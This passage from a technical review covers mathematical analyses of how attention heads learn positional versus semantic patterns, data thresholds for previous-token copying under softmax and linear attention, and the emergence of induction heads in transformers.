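For d = 1,000 the student has 1,000 weights, but its test error depends on only three numbers:

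- m, the average of h₁ (the average of h₂ is −m), which measures how far q points along the positional vector;
- θ, the covariance between hᵢ and cᵢ, which measures how far q points along the teacher's content vector;
- v, the variance of hᵢ.

The student's and teacher's attention weights depend on the tokens only through h and c. Because the tokens are Gaussian, h and c are jointly Gaussian, so their means, variances and covariances determine their distribution. The outputs contain the full tokens, but h and c depend on only two of the d directions in which a token can vary. In high dimensions, the test error is therefore the token variance times the average squared difference between the rows of the two attention matrices. Two students with the same m, θ and v have the same test error, even if their individual weights are very different. The overlaps m and θ are the order parameters of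 this model.

Cui and colleagues find the overlaps that training data produce by letting the number of sequences n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d. If n grew much faster than d, training would in effect minimize the population loss, and the effects of limited data would disappear. If n grew much more slowly, the data would contain too little information to locate a direction among d dimensions. At a fixed ratio, the effects of limited data remain, but random differences between datasets average out, so the overlaps of the best student approach fixed values that depend on n/d.

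Those values solve a set of self-consistent equations, which one can read as a loop:

1. Guess the overlaps. They determine how h is distributed for a sequence the student has not seen.
2. Add that sequence to the training set. Its h₁ and h₂ shift to reduce the error on that sequence, but the rest of the data resist the shift. Balancing the two is a small minimisation over h₁ and h₂.
3. Average the shifts over random sequences and multiply by n/d. This gives the pull of the whole training set on q, split into a part along p₁, a part along q* and noise in other directions.
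4. Combine the pull with the penalty on q to calculate new overlaps. At a solution, they equal the guess.

The equations can have several solutions, each describing a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero. The best solution is the one with the lowest training loss.

This derivation is not a full proof, because it assumes that a message-passing algorithm converges. The algorithm's fixed points coincide with the zero-gradient points of the loss. Cui and colleagues also derive the equations with the replica method, a heuristic calculation from statistical physics. The numerical support is good, though. In 30 runs at each of ten dimensions d between 10 and 500, with n/d = 1.5, the measured overlaps clustered around separate values for the two minima, and their scatter shrank as d grew.

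### Two minima and the threshold between them

There are two relevant kinds of solution. At the positional minimum, m is positive and θ is zero, so the student has learned nothing about the teacher's content vector. At the semantic minimum, θ is positive and m is zero, so the student ignores the positional vectors. Cui and colleagues found no solution with a lower training loss than these two, though they do not prove that none exists.

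For a wide range of w, the positional minimum has the lower training loss until n/d reaches a critical ratio, above which the semantic minimum does. Both minima exist near this ratio, so the overlaps of the best solution jump there, with m dropping to zero and θ rising from zero to a finite value. Lavie and colleagues find a similar jump for copying with softmax attention, but a continuous transition with linear attention.

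A rough intuition for the order is that the positional vectors are the same in every sequence, so each example pulls q along the same line. The pull towards q* appears only after averaging over many random tokens. With few examples, noise in the other dimensions hides it.

The critical ratio rises with w because the content-based part of the target becomes weaker. For random tokens, the teacher's content-based weight of a token on itself averages about 0.56, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Only predicting the variation around this average requires q*. Mixing reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06 at w = 0.3 and 0.04 at w = 0.6, so the student needs more data to detect the variation.

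The average, by contrast, doesn't distinguish the two strategies. Since c₁² is never negative, while c₁c₂ is as often negative as positive, a token tends to match itself better than it matches the other token. A semantic student therefore also gives more weight to a token's own position on average, close to the 0.6 in A, without using any positional vector. If a student at w = 0.3 matched q* exactly, its weights would typically differ from the target by only about 0.03. This probably makes the semantic solution more competitive in the main example than it would be for other choices of A.

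Cui and colleagues tested w = 0.3 in detail with d = 1,000, repeating each measurement on 24 random instances. They ran gradient descent on the full training set for 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.15, starting once from the positional vector and once from the teacher's vector. The difference between the final training losses changed sign close to the predicted ratio, and the overlaps agreed well with the theory. The test error also fell noticeably once the semantic solution became better.

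They repeated the comparison with a matrix A in which the first token puts weight 0.3 on itself and 0.7 on the second, and the second token puts 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the first. The overall pattern was the same, but the threshold moved. This is a useful check because the student can't reproduce such a matrix by position alone. With opposite positional vectors and tied weights, purely positional attention makes each token put at least half its attention on itself.

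The two strategies also coexist outside this model. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer with a feed-forward layer to count how often each letter occurs in a sequence, so that A B B C A B becomes 2 3 3 1 2 3. They trained a semantic version without positional information and a positional version with semantic information removed from the attention scores. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy. In the semantic version, identical letters attended to each other. In the positional version, the attention pattern hardly changed with the input, and the feed-forward layer did the counting. Both solutions changed only slightly after the missing weights were unfrozen and training continued. Ordinary training can therefore leave a network in either solution, but Cui and colleagues did not calculate a threshold between them for this experiment.

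### Attention against a fixed matrix

A drop in test error at the threshold doesn't show that attention is the right tool for the task. Cui and colleagues therefore compare the student with a much simpler model, a linear layer that mixes the tokens with a trainable 2 × 2 matrix. This baseline can't respond to content at all. It has only four weights, so in the limit of many sequences it learns the best fixed matrix exactly, namely the average of the target:

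W = (1 − w) · E[softmax(ccᵀ)] + w · A

At w = 0.3, this gives each token a weight of about 0.57 on itself. The baseline's error doesn't depend on n/d, since even a small ratio provides far more sequences than fitting four weights requires.

Below the threshold at w = 0.3, the linear baseline beats attention. Both use position, but the student's attention is noisier than the baseline's fixed matrix because h₁ and h₂ always include the tokens as well as the positional vectors. Even if q points exactly along p₁, the tokens add random variation with a standard deviation of m/2. Matching an average weight of 0.57 takes an m of about 0.35, and the student's weight on the same token then varies by about 0.05 from sequence to sequence, for reasons unrelated to the target.

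Attention beats the fixed matrix only above a second critical ratio, which was at least as high as the first in every setting that Cui and colleagues tried. Between the two ratios, the semantic solution has the lower training loss, but the student's estimate of q* is still too noisy to outperform the fixed matrix. At w = 0.3, the fixed matrix typically misses the target by about 0.06, twice as much as a student with enough data to copy q*.

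The comparison also shows that the first threshold concerns which minimum fits the training data better, while the second concerns predictions on new data. A head could therefore switch to attending by content before doing so makes it more accurate than a fixed attention pattern.

### Less restricted students

The equations extend to correlated tokens, separate query and key vectors, students of higher rank and low-rank value matrices, but become much longer. For such variants, Cui and colleagues report experiments rather than solutions. The switch required more data when tokens were correlated. It also required more data when queries and keys were separate, presumably because the student had twice as many weights to estimate. Adding a trainable value matrix barely changed the threshold.

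The rank-two student provides the most direct test of the choice between strategies. Its score matrix uses two vectors, so one can follow position while the other follows content. When Cui and colleagues started one vector at p₁ and the other at q*, the student did about as well as it did from the better of two other starting points, with both vectors at p₁ or both at q*. They still found a broadly similar transition when they compared those two starting points, although the results were noisier. This suggests that the strict choice between position and content is partly due to the small capacity of a rank-one head.

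The amount of data needed to reach the threshold also depends on the width of the queries and keys. For d = 1,000, a ratio of n/d = 2 means 2,000 sequences. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, point out that practical transformers use query and key widths comparable to the embedding dimension, while earlier solvable models require much smaller ones. When the width grows with d, the natural scale for the data becomes n/d², and a ratio of 2 means two million sequences. They also find sharp thresholds at this scale, but these concern how well the best possible predictor can recover the teacher, not whether a head uses position or content.

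Thresholds can also persist in deeper models. In *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum amount of data needed for better-than-random predictions in stacks of attention layers with tied, low-rank weights. This is again a limit for an ideal learner that knows how the data are generated, so it doesn't establish which attention pattern ordinary training would produce.

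### The better minimum is not always where training ends

These results describe the lowest point of the training loss, which gradient descent may not reach. In the main experiments, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent near the minimum they wanted to measure. To reach the semantic minimum, they started from q*, the answer the student is supposed to learn. These runs confirm that the two minima exist and have the predicted losses, but they don't show that training would find the better one.

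From random starts, training with the Adam optimiser at n/d = 2 and d = 100 could end in either minimum. In larger dimensions, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many reached neither. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open whether any training method reliably finds the lower minimum from a random start.

The calculation compares the best solutions for different datasets. It doesn't follow one network as training continues, and a network in the positional minimum could stay there after the semantic minimum became deeper. Public accounts have been less careful about this distinction. In TUN's news article *How AI Transitions From Word Positions to Word Meanings*, Cui describes the strategy as shifting abruptly "if training continues and the network receives enough data".

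### Which minimum SGD finds

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses a closely related model trained with one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step uses a fresh sequence, so the number of steps equals the number of sequences. With small steps, training follows the population loss. There is no critical n/d because there is no fixed dataset. The paper instead varies w and a setting a, which controls how strongly the teacher's positional part favours a token's own position.

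In this version, the student's vector has a fixed length and the loss compares the attention matrices directly instead of the mixed tokens, so the values of w at which behaviour changes don't apply to the model of Cui and colleagues. Two overlaps, one positional and one semantic, again describe the student completely.

Both overlaps start at about 1/√d (0.03 for d = 1,000), as they would for any two random vectors. The gradient is zero when both overlaps are zero, because q and −q give the same attention weights. The curvature there isn't zero, so this point is a saddle and the overlaps grow away from it exponentially, each at its own rate. Leaving the saddle takes on the order of d steps, up to logarithmic factors, and the rest of training is comparatively fast.

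The direction of steepest descent at the saddle usually decides where SGD ends, and this direction depends on the curvature at the start rather than on the depths of the minima. Arnaboldi and colleagues find six kinds of behaviour as w and a vary:

| Minima of the population loss | What SGD does |
|---|---|
| Positional only | Reaches it |
| Both, positional lower | Reaches the positional minimum |
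| Both, semantic lower | Reaches the positional minimum, although it is worse |
| Semantic only | Starts towards position, then turns to the semantic minimum |
| Both, semantic lower | Reaches the semantic minimum |
| Semantic only | Reaches it directly |

In this family of tasks, SGD can settle on position when content would be better, but the reverse happens in none of the six cases. The third case is the most serious problem for treating the threshold as a law of training, because the population loss already corresponds to unlimited data. More data wouldn't remove the positional minimum, and SGD would still head for it.

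At a = 1, the theory predicts that outcomes change from semantic to positional at w ≈ 0.64. At w = 0.67, the semantic minimum is still the lower one, yet most simulated runs with d = 1,000 ended in the positional minimum. Some reached the semantic minimum, so Arnaboldi and colleagues estimated the probability of reaching it for a range of w, using 64 runs at each value. This probability fell gradually from high to low near the predicted point. It fell even more gradually with d = 100, and they expect a sharp step only in the limit of infinite d.

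The exponential growth explains why. When the faster overlap reaches order one, the slower one has grown to roughly d^(−(1−r)/2), where r is the ratio of the slower growth rate to the faster. For d = 1,000 and r = 0.9, this is about 0.7, so a small advantage for the slower overlap at the random start can reverse the outcome. For r = 0.5, it is about 0.18, so a reversal is much less likely.

In the fourth case in the table, training does go from position to content. This case is the closest match to the popular account of the work by Cui and colleagues. The student first aligns almost fully with the positional vector, although no minimum exists there. It then stays for a long time in a region where the loss is nearly flat, and finally turns towards the only minimum, which is semantic. During that stretch the run would look as if it had settled on position, and stopping it then would leave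 a positional head.

Positional vectors can also change how fast training starts. Arnaboldi and colleagues expand the loss around the starting point and define k as the order of the first term that gives SGD a signal. SGD then needs on the order of d sequences to leave the starting point for k = 1, d log² d for k = 2, and d^(k−1) for larger k. They prove that adding positional vectors to the student can lower k but never raise it. In one of their examples, k falls from 4 to 2, which for d = 1,000 cuts the number of sequences from a billion to roughly 50,000, ignoring constants.

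But this speedup concerns only the escape from initialization. Under their criterion, growth in either overlap counts as progress, and the new escape route may lead to a positional minimum that would not exist without the positional vectors. Positional information can therefore speed up early training but make the final solution worse.

### A teacher without a transition

An abrupt switch isn't inevitable even if a task combines position and content. Arnaboldi and colleagues also describe a teacher that adds positional vectors to its tokens before the softmax, as the student does. Its own vector is a mixture,

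q* = √(1 − w²) · (content direction) + w · (positional direction)

As w increases, the best student moves smoothly from semantic to positional attention. The paper leaves the details and numerical tests to future work. The change is smooth because one vector contains both strategies, so they no longer compete. If the student has the same positional vectors, it can copy q* exactly and reach zero loss at every w. At w = 0.6, for instance, its semantic overlap is 0.8 and its positional overlap is 0.6.

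In the original task, the teacher adds the two attention matrices after the softmax. In general, a rank-one student can only approximate that sum, and there are two competing approximations. The original teacher resembles a layer that adds the outputs of a positional head and a semantic head. The variant resembles a single head whose scores contain both kinds of information, as ordinary attention scores do.

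This narrows what the threshold result implies. A single head should switch abruptly between position and content if the task needs two heads but has only one. The change can be gradual if one set of scores can combine position and content. The variant has only been studied with unlimited data, so a shortage of data might still create a threshold there too.

### Thresholds that do carry over to training

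A more recent paper, *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), describes a different kind of data threshold, one that does hold for training from random starts. It studies how much data several heads need before they take on different roles. Each sequence contains one relevant token among random ones, and the model has to return it. The relevant token carries a hidden signal made up of a few fixed directions in embedding space. Each head has one trainable vector and attends to tokens that point along it, and the model averages the heads' outputs. The model has no positional vectors, so all attention is semantic.

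In the simplest version, the signal has one constant part and one part whose sign flips at random between sequences. Two identical heads can use the constant part, but they have to differ to use the other part, with one head responding to each sign. The best solution has identical heads below a critical n/d. Above it, the heads differ, with overlaps that grow continuously from zero.

The threshold in Cui and colleagues' positional-semantic model is different because the overlaps jump there, which seems to matter a great deal for training. Catteau and colleagues ran a gradient-based optimiser from random starts, with d = 2,000 and ten seeds, and reached the predicted best solutions. A plausible reason is that their specialised solution grows out of the unspecialised one, so the optimiser doesn't have to leave one minimum to find another. In the positional-semantic model, the two minima are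 separate.

They make the link to training time explicit for a second version, in which several hidden directions vary independently. Let C be the steepest downward curvature of the population loss at the point where all the heads are zero, λ the penalty on the weights and σ₀ the size of the random initial weights. Then

critical n/d ≈ λ/C and specialisation time ≈ log(√d/σ₀)/C

The first formula gives the amount of data needed to learn the strongest direction from a fixed dataset, and the second gives the time SGD needs to learn it from fresh data. If C doubles, both halve. The relation is exact only in a limit of large penalty and tiny initial weights, and it applies only to the first direction the heads learn.

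Even so, it clarifies what goes wrong in the choice between position and content. The curvature at a single point sets both the data threshold for specialisation and when specialisation begins in training. The data threshold for the choice between position and content depends instead on the relative depths of two minima, while SGD follows the curvature at the start, which may not lead it to the deeper minimum.

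When there are several hidden directions of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data for each weaker one. This resembles the effect of dataset size that Yüksel and colleagues observed for lags. It also suggests that a head might use either position or content, depending on which gives the stronger signal at a given dataset size, but testing this would require a model with positional vectors, which this one lacks.

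Catteau and colleagues warn anyone looking for such transitions in attention maps that heads trained with a weak penalty can start to differ before they specialise, because they fit random details of the training set. Their overlaps with the hidden directions are still identical at that point, so the difference between the heads doesn't help them find the relevant token in new sequences.

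## When copying the previous token appears: softmax and linear attention compared

In the models of Cui and colleagues and of Catteau and colleagues, heads learn one of several useful attention patterns or divide the patterns among themselves. Lavie and colleagues (2026) use a related calculation to find how many training sequences a head needs before it copies the previous token at all. That number depends on the softmax, which makes the shift to copying abrupt instead of gradual.

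### The copying task

Each training sequence consists of L tokens drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of V. The target at every position is the previous token. The calculation treats the sequence as circular, so the target at the first position is the last token. The rule never changes, so the model doesn't need to infer anything from the context. The training signal is also much more direct than in the two-layer induction circuit.

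The model has one layer with one head, a merged query-key matrix and an output matrix, but no causal mask, MLP or residual connection. The linear version uses the scores directly as attention weights, so they can be negative and need not sum to 1.

### From thousands of weights to two numbers

Lavie and colleagues take a Bayesian approach. Before training, all the model's weights have Gaussian distributions, which form the prior. After n training sequences, the probability of a set of weights (the posterior) is proportional to

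prior × exp(−squared error / 2σ²)

σ² is formally the variance of noise in the targets, and in practice it sets the strength of weight decay. The most probable weights minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and a larger σ² makes the penalty stronger relative to the error.

Many different weights produce the same attention pattern. Integrating out the weights means adding up the probabilities of all of them, which gives the probability of the pattern itself. In a very wide model this takes three steps:

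1. The dot product of two embedded vectors settles to a fixed value, which depends only on whether they share a token and whether they share a position.
2. Given these dot products, a random query-key matrix produces Gaussian scores. Every attention pattern therefore has a prior probability, and patterns that need large scores are improbable.
3. For a fixed pattern, the outputs are linear in the output matrix and so also Gaussian. This gives a formula for how well the pattern explains the targets.

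The negative logarithm of the resulting probability is a cost for each attention pattern, and the most probable pattern has the lowest cost.

Symmetry simplifies the cost further. Because the tokens are independent, all the positions that a given position should not copy are interchangeable. An attention pattern that respects this symmetry gives each position the weight u/L and adds c/√L to the previous token's weight. The order parameters u and c measure the strength of uniform averaging and of copying, respectively. Lavie and colleagues found that this reduction captured almost the whole attention pattern in trained models, except in some linear models near the change from averaging to copying.

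With softmax, the weights must sum to 1, so only one number is left to choose.

### Prior against data

Let A be the softmax weight on the previous token and B the weight on each of the others, so that B = (1 − A)/(L − 1). With unit prior variances, and leaving out constants and a factor close to 1, the cost is proportional to

[ln(A/B)]² − (n/σ²) · (1 − 1/V) · A² / [A² + (L − 1)B² + σ²V/(nL)]

The first term comes from the prior. The previous token's score exceeds the others by ln(A/B), which is zero for uniform attention and positive whenever attention favors the previous token.

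The second term is the gain from fitting the data. Without the last part of its denominator, the fraction would be the share of the attended signal's strength that comes from the correct token. This share is 1/L for uniform attention and 1 for perfect copying. The last part of the denominator reduces the gain because the model also has to learn its output matrix from the same data.

More data increases the gain but leaves the prior term unchanged, so copying eventually dominates. The formula contains n and σ² only as the ratio n/σ², so halving σ² halves the number of sequences needed for copying to dominate. That number therefore depends on the weight decay as well as the task.

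### Second-order and first-order transitions

Physicists distinguish two ways in which the lowest point of a cost curve can change. Take a curve of the form

cost(m) = ½rm² + ¼m⁴

For positive r, the function has a single minimum at m = 0. When r falls below zero, that minimum becomes a local maximum, and two new minima appear at m = ±√(−r). For example, they are at ±0.1 when r = −0.01 and at ±0.2 when r = −0.04. This is a second-order transition because the order parameter m changes continuously but starts to grow exactly at r = 0.

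In a first-order transition, such as the one between positional and semantic attention, the lowest point of the loss jumps from one valley to another that has become deeper. The first valley can still exist after the jump.

Linear attention goes through a second-order transition. With little data, its loss is lowest at u = c = 0, where the head outputs zero regardless of the context. At a first threshold, this point becomes unstable in the averaging direction. For L = 25, V = 5 and σ² = 30, the formula gives a threshold of about 23 sequences. The averaging strength u then rises from zero to about 0.14 at 25 sequences, 0.23 at 30 and 0.42 at 100.

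Copying becomes dominant later, without a second transition. Flipping the signs of u, c and the output matrix together leaves the loss unchanged, and the first transition fixes these signs. After that, c grows smoothly and u shrinks as the amount of data increases, so the change is a crossover.

Lavie and colleagues suggest that the averaging stage corresponds to learning simple token statistics, which would make it similar to the frequency plateau on Markov chains. But their formula suggests that, at the start, the head is learning a constant answer much more than it is counting tokens. At the threshold, the push towards averaging is proportional to L(L + V) + (V − 1), which is 750 + 4 in this example. The 750 comes from learning that every token has an average probability of 1/V, and only the 4 comes from using which tokens occur in the particular sequence.

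A softmax head doesn't have to learn to average, since its weights sum to 1 from the beginning. It has no first stage, and its cost has two competing minima instead. Minimising the softmax cost numerically for the same example gives the following weights:

| Training sequences | Weight on the previous token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 |
| 200 | 0.047 |
| Just below 276 | 0.057 |
| Just above 276 | 0.19 |
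| 800 | 0.36 |

Uniform attention would give each position a weight of 0.04. A weight of 0.19 is enough to amount to copying because each of the other 24 positions gets only 0.034, and their tokens are unrelated to one another. If the output matrix has the best possible scale, the jump reduces the unexplained share of the variance in the targets from about 92% to 44%. The weight is well below 1 even at 800 sequences because σ² = 30 is strong regularisation.

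### How the thresholds grow with length

If σ² grows in proportion to L, the first linear threshold scales as V², the start of the linear crossover as L^(3/2)V^(1/2), and the softmax jump as L ln²L. For V = 5 and σ² = 1.2L, which gives 30 at L = 25, the full formulas of Lavie and colleagues give approximately these numbers of sequences:

| Change | L = 25 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
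| Linear attention starts averaging | 23 | 28 | 30 |
| Linear attention starts shifting to copying | 322 | 2,660 | 84,800 |
| Softmax attention jumps to copying | 252 | 1,850 | 38,600 |

The softmax formula is a large-L approximation, which explains why it gives 252 rather than 276 for the shortest length.

The logarithm arises because the softmax exponentiates its scores. For the previous token to get as much weight as all the others together, its score must exceed theirs by ln(L − 1), which is 3.2 for 25 tokens and only 6.9 for 1,000. The prior term is the square of this difference. A linear head has to produce the large weight directly.

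Lavie and colleagues say softmax reduces the data needed by a factor of order √(LV), but this leaves out the logarithm, which matters at realistic lengths. In the table, softmax needs less data by a factor of 1.3 at 25 tokens, 1.4 at 100 and 2.2 at 1,000. The scaling also depends on how σ² is chosen. If σ² stays fixed as sequences get longer, each threshold loses one factor of L, and the softmax threshold grows only as ln²L.

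For the first linear transition, Lavie and colleagues give two values, 23 and about 100 sequences, although they list only one setting for these runs (L = 25, V = 5 and σ² = 30). The formula gives 23 for this setting, and in their analysis of the trained models, attention also departs from zero at about 20 sequences. The formula doesn't support 100 as the threshold, since averaging is already well developed by then. The value of 100 is probably a rough reading of where the change becomes obvious in the plots.

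### Tests with Adam and Langevin sampling

Lavie and colleagues trained ten models of width 10,000 at each of 14 dataset sizes between 1 and 800 sequences. They first used the Adam optimiser and then Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to gradient descent. Run for long enough, Langevin sampling visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability.

Results from both methods closely matched the predictions. In linear models, averaging appeared first, then weakened beyond about 400 sequences as copying strengthened. The Langevin results differed somewhat from the theory between 300 and 600 sequences, where the cost function is unusually flat and the noise can move the weights far. In softmax models, copying appeared abruptly near 300 sequences, and the predicted threshold also held when Lavie and colleagues varied the sequence length and vocabulary size.

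After Adam training, however, the linear models fell into two groups with different test losses, and Lavie and colleagues reported results only for the group with the lower loss, which had reached the global minimum. Because they selected runs by loss and not by attention pattern, the comparison is still a fair test of where the global minimum lies, but it doesn't show how often training finds it. The other group may have learned averaging and copying with opposite signs, because the objective barely changes when only one of the two signs flips.

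All the softmax runs reached the global minimum, so none had to be left out. But according to the finite-length formula, two minima coexist only between about 266 and 297 sequences, and 275 is the only dataset size in the experiment within that range. So at the other sizes, including 250 and 300, the runs had only one minimum to reach.

The range should be much wider for longer sequences. At L = 1,000, the same formula still has a local minimum near uniform attention with seven or eight times as many sequences as the jump requires. A head that starts with uniform attention could then keep averaging even though copying is the better solution, much as training can end in the worse minimum in the choice between position and content. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent without noise can remain in a local minimum. The softmax advantage in the table therefore applies to the best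 attention pattern, which training might need considerably more data to reach.

The Langevin runs are also not a fully independent check, because they started from the weights that Adam found. In theory their final distribution doesn't depend on the starting point, but a finite run may never cross a region of high loss between two minima.

### The contrast on other tasks

In the copying task, the token to copy is always one position back, so linear attention can represent the right solution and mainly needs more data to reach it. The gap between softmax and linear attention is more fundamental when the position of the relevant token changes from sequence to sequence. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, study such a task, where one token in each sequence determines a numerical target. This token tends to have a larger overlap with a hidden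 direction than the other tokens. The model has to learn both the direction and how to compute the target from the token.

In this task, the probability that a token is the relevant one is proportional to the exponential of its overlap times the signal strength. If the signal strength is 1 and two tokens have overlaps of 2 and 0, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be relevant. A softmax computes exactly these probabilities, and Duranthon and colleagues prove that softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error. Linear attention has a higher error even with unlimited data. Both the exponential and the normalisation contribute to this gap.

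When the number of training sequences is only proportional to the embedding dimension, softmax attention is no longer optimal, but it still consistently has lower error than linear attention. Gradient-based training reached the predicted solutions. Duranthon and colleagues also cite earlier tests of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In those tests, alternatives to softmax attention performed about as well on general language tasks but consistently worse at retrieving a fact from a long text.

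The difference between softmax and linear attention can disappear when many tokens each contribute a little. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) considers in-context linear regression, where the model has to infer a linear rule from the examples in its prompt. For Gaussian inputs, the output and gradients of softmax attention approach those of a normalised linear version as the prompt gets longer. This happens because weighting standard Gaussian vectors x by exp(k·x) moves their average from zero to k, so the result is linear in k. In the experiments, linear attention was consistently better than softmax, though the gap shrank as prompts got longer.

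Softmax helps a head single out one token, which a previous-token head has to do, but neither kind of attention is better in general.

### Does copying appear without warning?

Lavie and colleagues argue that the kind of transition matters for AI safety. Near a second-order transition, the valley flattens before its lowest point moves, so random fluctuations grow and could serve as a warning. They argue that a first-order transition gives no such warning. Since softmax attention goes through a first-order transition, nobody could predict from observable quantities when copying will begin, and this may limit what developers can monitor.

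The calculation supports only a much narrower claim. Like the positional-semantic threshold, this transition depends on the amount of data, so a single training run doesn't approach it. The closest equivalent would be to train a series of models on increasingly large datasets and look for signs of copying in the models trained on the smaller ones.

Even there, the softmax formula shows a weak sign of copying before the jump. The previous token's weight rises from 0.042 at 100 sequences to 0.057 just before the jump, when it is more than 40% above the uniform value. This rise hardly affects the loss and would be easy to overlook in a plot, but someone who already suspected that copying would appear could measure it. The theory also gives the threshold in advance, so an abrupt change can be predictable, at least in a task simple enough to calculate.

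Linear and softmax attention don't differ in training time in any simple way. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, a one-layer, one-head model with linear attention and a causal mask must add each neighbouring pair in a sequence of 16 numbers, modulo 17. Every training step uses a new batch, so the amount of stored data plays no role. The loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, although the model has no softmax.

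The attention pattern, by contrast, changed gradually. Gopalani and Hu, who ran the experiment, measured the share of total attention, in absolute value, that fell on the positions needed for each sum. This share rose from nearly 0 to nearly 0.8, and it rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely decreased. Multiplying the attention at the correct positions by a constant greater than 1 during training made the model learn faster, and a constant below 1 delayed learning. This suggests that the hidden progress in attention helps end the plateau. They report similar results with softmax attention. In this task, monitoring the right part of the attention pattern would have given warning that the plateau was about to end, but choosing that part required knowing the solution.

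The copying model also leaves out several things that could change the type of transition. Its tokens are independent, so only attending to the correct position helps, but neighbouring tokens in natural text are related, so attending to roughly the right place may already help. In a two-layer model, the value of copying depends on what the second layer has learned. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer model with a causal mask as the natural next step, partly to find out whether the type of transition stays the same.

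Language models provide a more direct example of an abrupt change that is predictable. Induction heads appear suddenly in pretraining, but the equation of Aoyama and colleagues gives the number of updates this takes as roughly

574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C the context length in tokens. For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Across their models, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. The formula is a fit to past training runs and doesn't explain why the heads form when they do, but a developer could apply it before training begins.

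## How the predictions compare with larger models and natural text

The proofs so far cover small models and artificial data. Two analyses from 2026 come closer to natural language. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues calculate the first steps of training for an attention-only transformer on real text. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues analyse how a one-layer model's attention concentrates on a frequent token and then spreads out again. The table compares both with the main earlier analyses.

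| Analysis | Position encoding | Weights trained | Training order | Data | Heads per layer | Proved or calculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Fixed random vector per position | Output matrix and two key matrices | One step each, from the output down | Unlimited | 1 | Each step stores the right pairs |
| Nichani and colleagues | Full position-position block | That block and a token-comparison block | First layer, then second | Unlimited | 1 | The first layer finds every parent |
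| Edelman and colleagues | One number per lag | Lag numbers and a token-comparison matrix | Together, for two steps | Unlimited | 1 | Lag 1 takes the lead at the second step |
| Chen, Sheen and colleagues | One number per lag | Lag numbers, feed-forward coefficients, one multiplier | Three stages | Unlimited | Several, each starting near its own lag | The model selects an informative set of lags |
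| Muşat and colleagues | Random vectors, with a fixed link from item to label | All, reducible to 19 numbers | Together | Unlimited | 1 | Formation times of order N, N² and N² for N pairs |
| Yüksel and colleagues | One score per position | Attention scores and value matrices | Together | Unlimited | Several | Heads share the strongest position, then separate (proved phase by phase) |
| Cui and colleagues | Two opposite vectors | One query-key vector | None; compares solutions | Finite | 1 | Data threshold between position and content (not fully proved) |
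| Lavie and colleagues | Position embeddings | Query-key and output matrices | None; compares solutions | Finite | 1 | Data threshold for copying (calculated) |
| Im and colleagues | One number per lag in each layer | All except the embeddings | Together, early steps only | Any fixed dataset | 1 | Formulas for the early weights |
| Chen, Lin and colleagues | None | All, including embeddings | Together | Unlimited | 1 | Stages of focus and dilution |

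No analysis in the table combines position encoding, several heads and finite data and also trains all the weights at once. Language models have all these features, so they fall outside the assumptions of every result listed. If a language model behaves as the theory predicts, that is evidence for the general mechanism more than for any particular theorem.

### Abrupt emergence

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported that induction heads appear suddenly and early in the training of language models with at least two layers, and that the models' ability to learn from context improves sharply at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites experiments in which removing heads showed that attention-only models rely on induction heads for this ability. All the proofs came later and were meant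 to explain the abrupt emergence already observed, so reproducing it is weaker evidence than a new prediction would be.

Aoyama and colleagues measured the change in more detail by training GPT-2-type models from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text and testing them on random sequences repeated twice. They recorded how much each repeated token attended to the token that followed its first occurrence. In a model with 125 million parameters, this attention rose abruptly, and the correct token moved up the model's ranking at about the same time. Accuracy rose slightly later, because a prediction is counted as correct only when the right token ranks first.

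The data affect how abrupt the change is. The rise was gentler with shorter contexts, and no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues also selected text so that fewer passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. This made the rise flatter but did not significantly change when it began.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested the explanation for the abruptness, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. Their two-layer transformers saw two images with labels and then had to label a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels changed from sequence to sequence. The experimenters replaced some of the network's internal activations with ideal ones from the start of training and let the rest learn, a method they call clamping:

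- With perfect previous-token attention in one first-layer head, the loss still dropped abruptly, with a similar profile.
- With the whole first-layer output in place, the drop became much sharper, lasting about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.
- With everything in place except the copying of the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly and exponentially.

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first layer, the matching in the second layer and the copying to the output. These correspond closely to the numbers α, β and γ in the equations of Muşat and colleagues. The equations also explain why perfect attention alone changes so little. Their model passes on whatever it attends to without training, whereas the image-label network must learn to do this. The agreement is only qualitative, because the equations describe long lists of pairs and the image-label sequences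 contain two pairs.

The trained network was also more redundant than the one-head theories allow. It had three previous-token heads, and all eight second-layer heads behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. This resembles the competitive phase that Yüksel and colleagues describe, in which all heads learn the same pattern. In this network, there may have been no useful second pattern for the heads to learn.

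### Which weights align first

Bietti and colleagues predict that the output weights align first, then the second layer's attention and finally the previous-token head. Im and colleagues test the first part of this order on text. They expand the gradient around small initial weights and keep only the largest term for each matrix. After s steps with learning rate η, these terms grow as follows:

| Weights | Growth | First change | What the term contains |
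|---|---|---|---|
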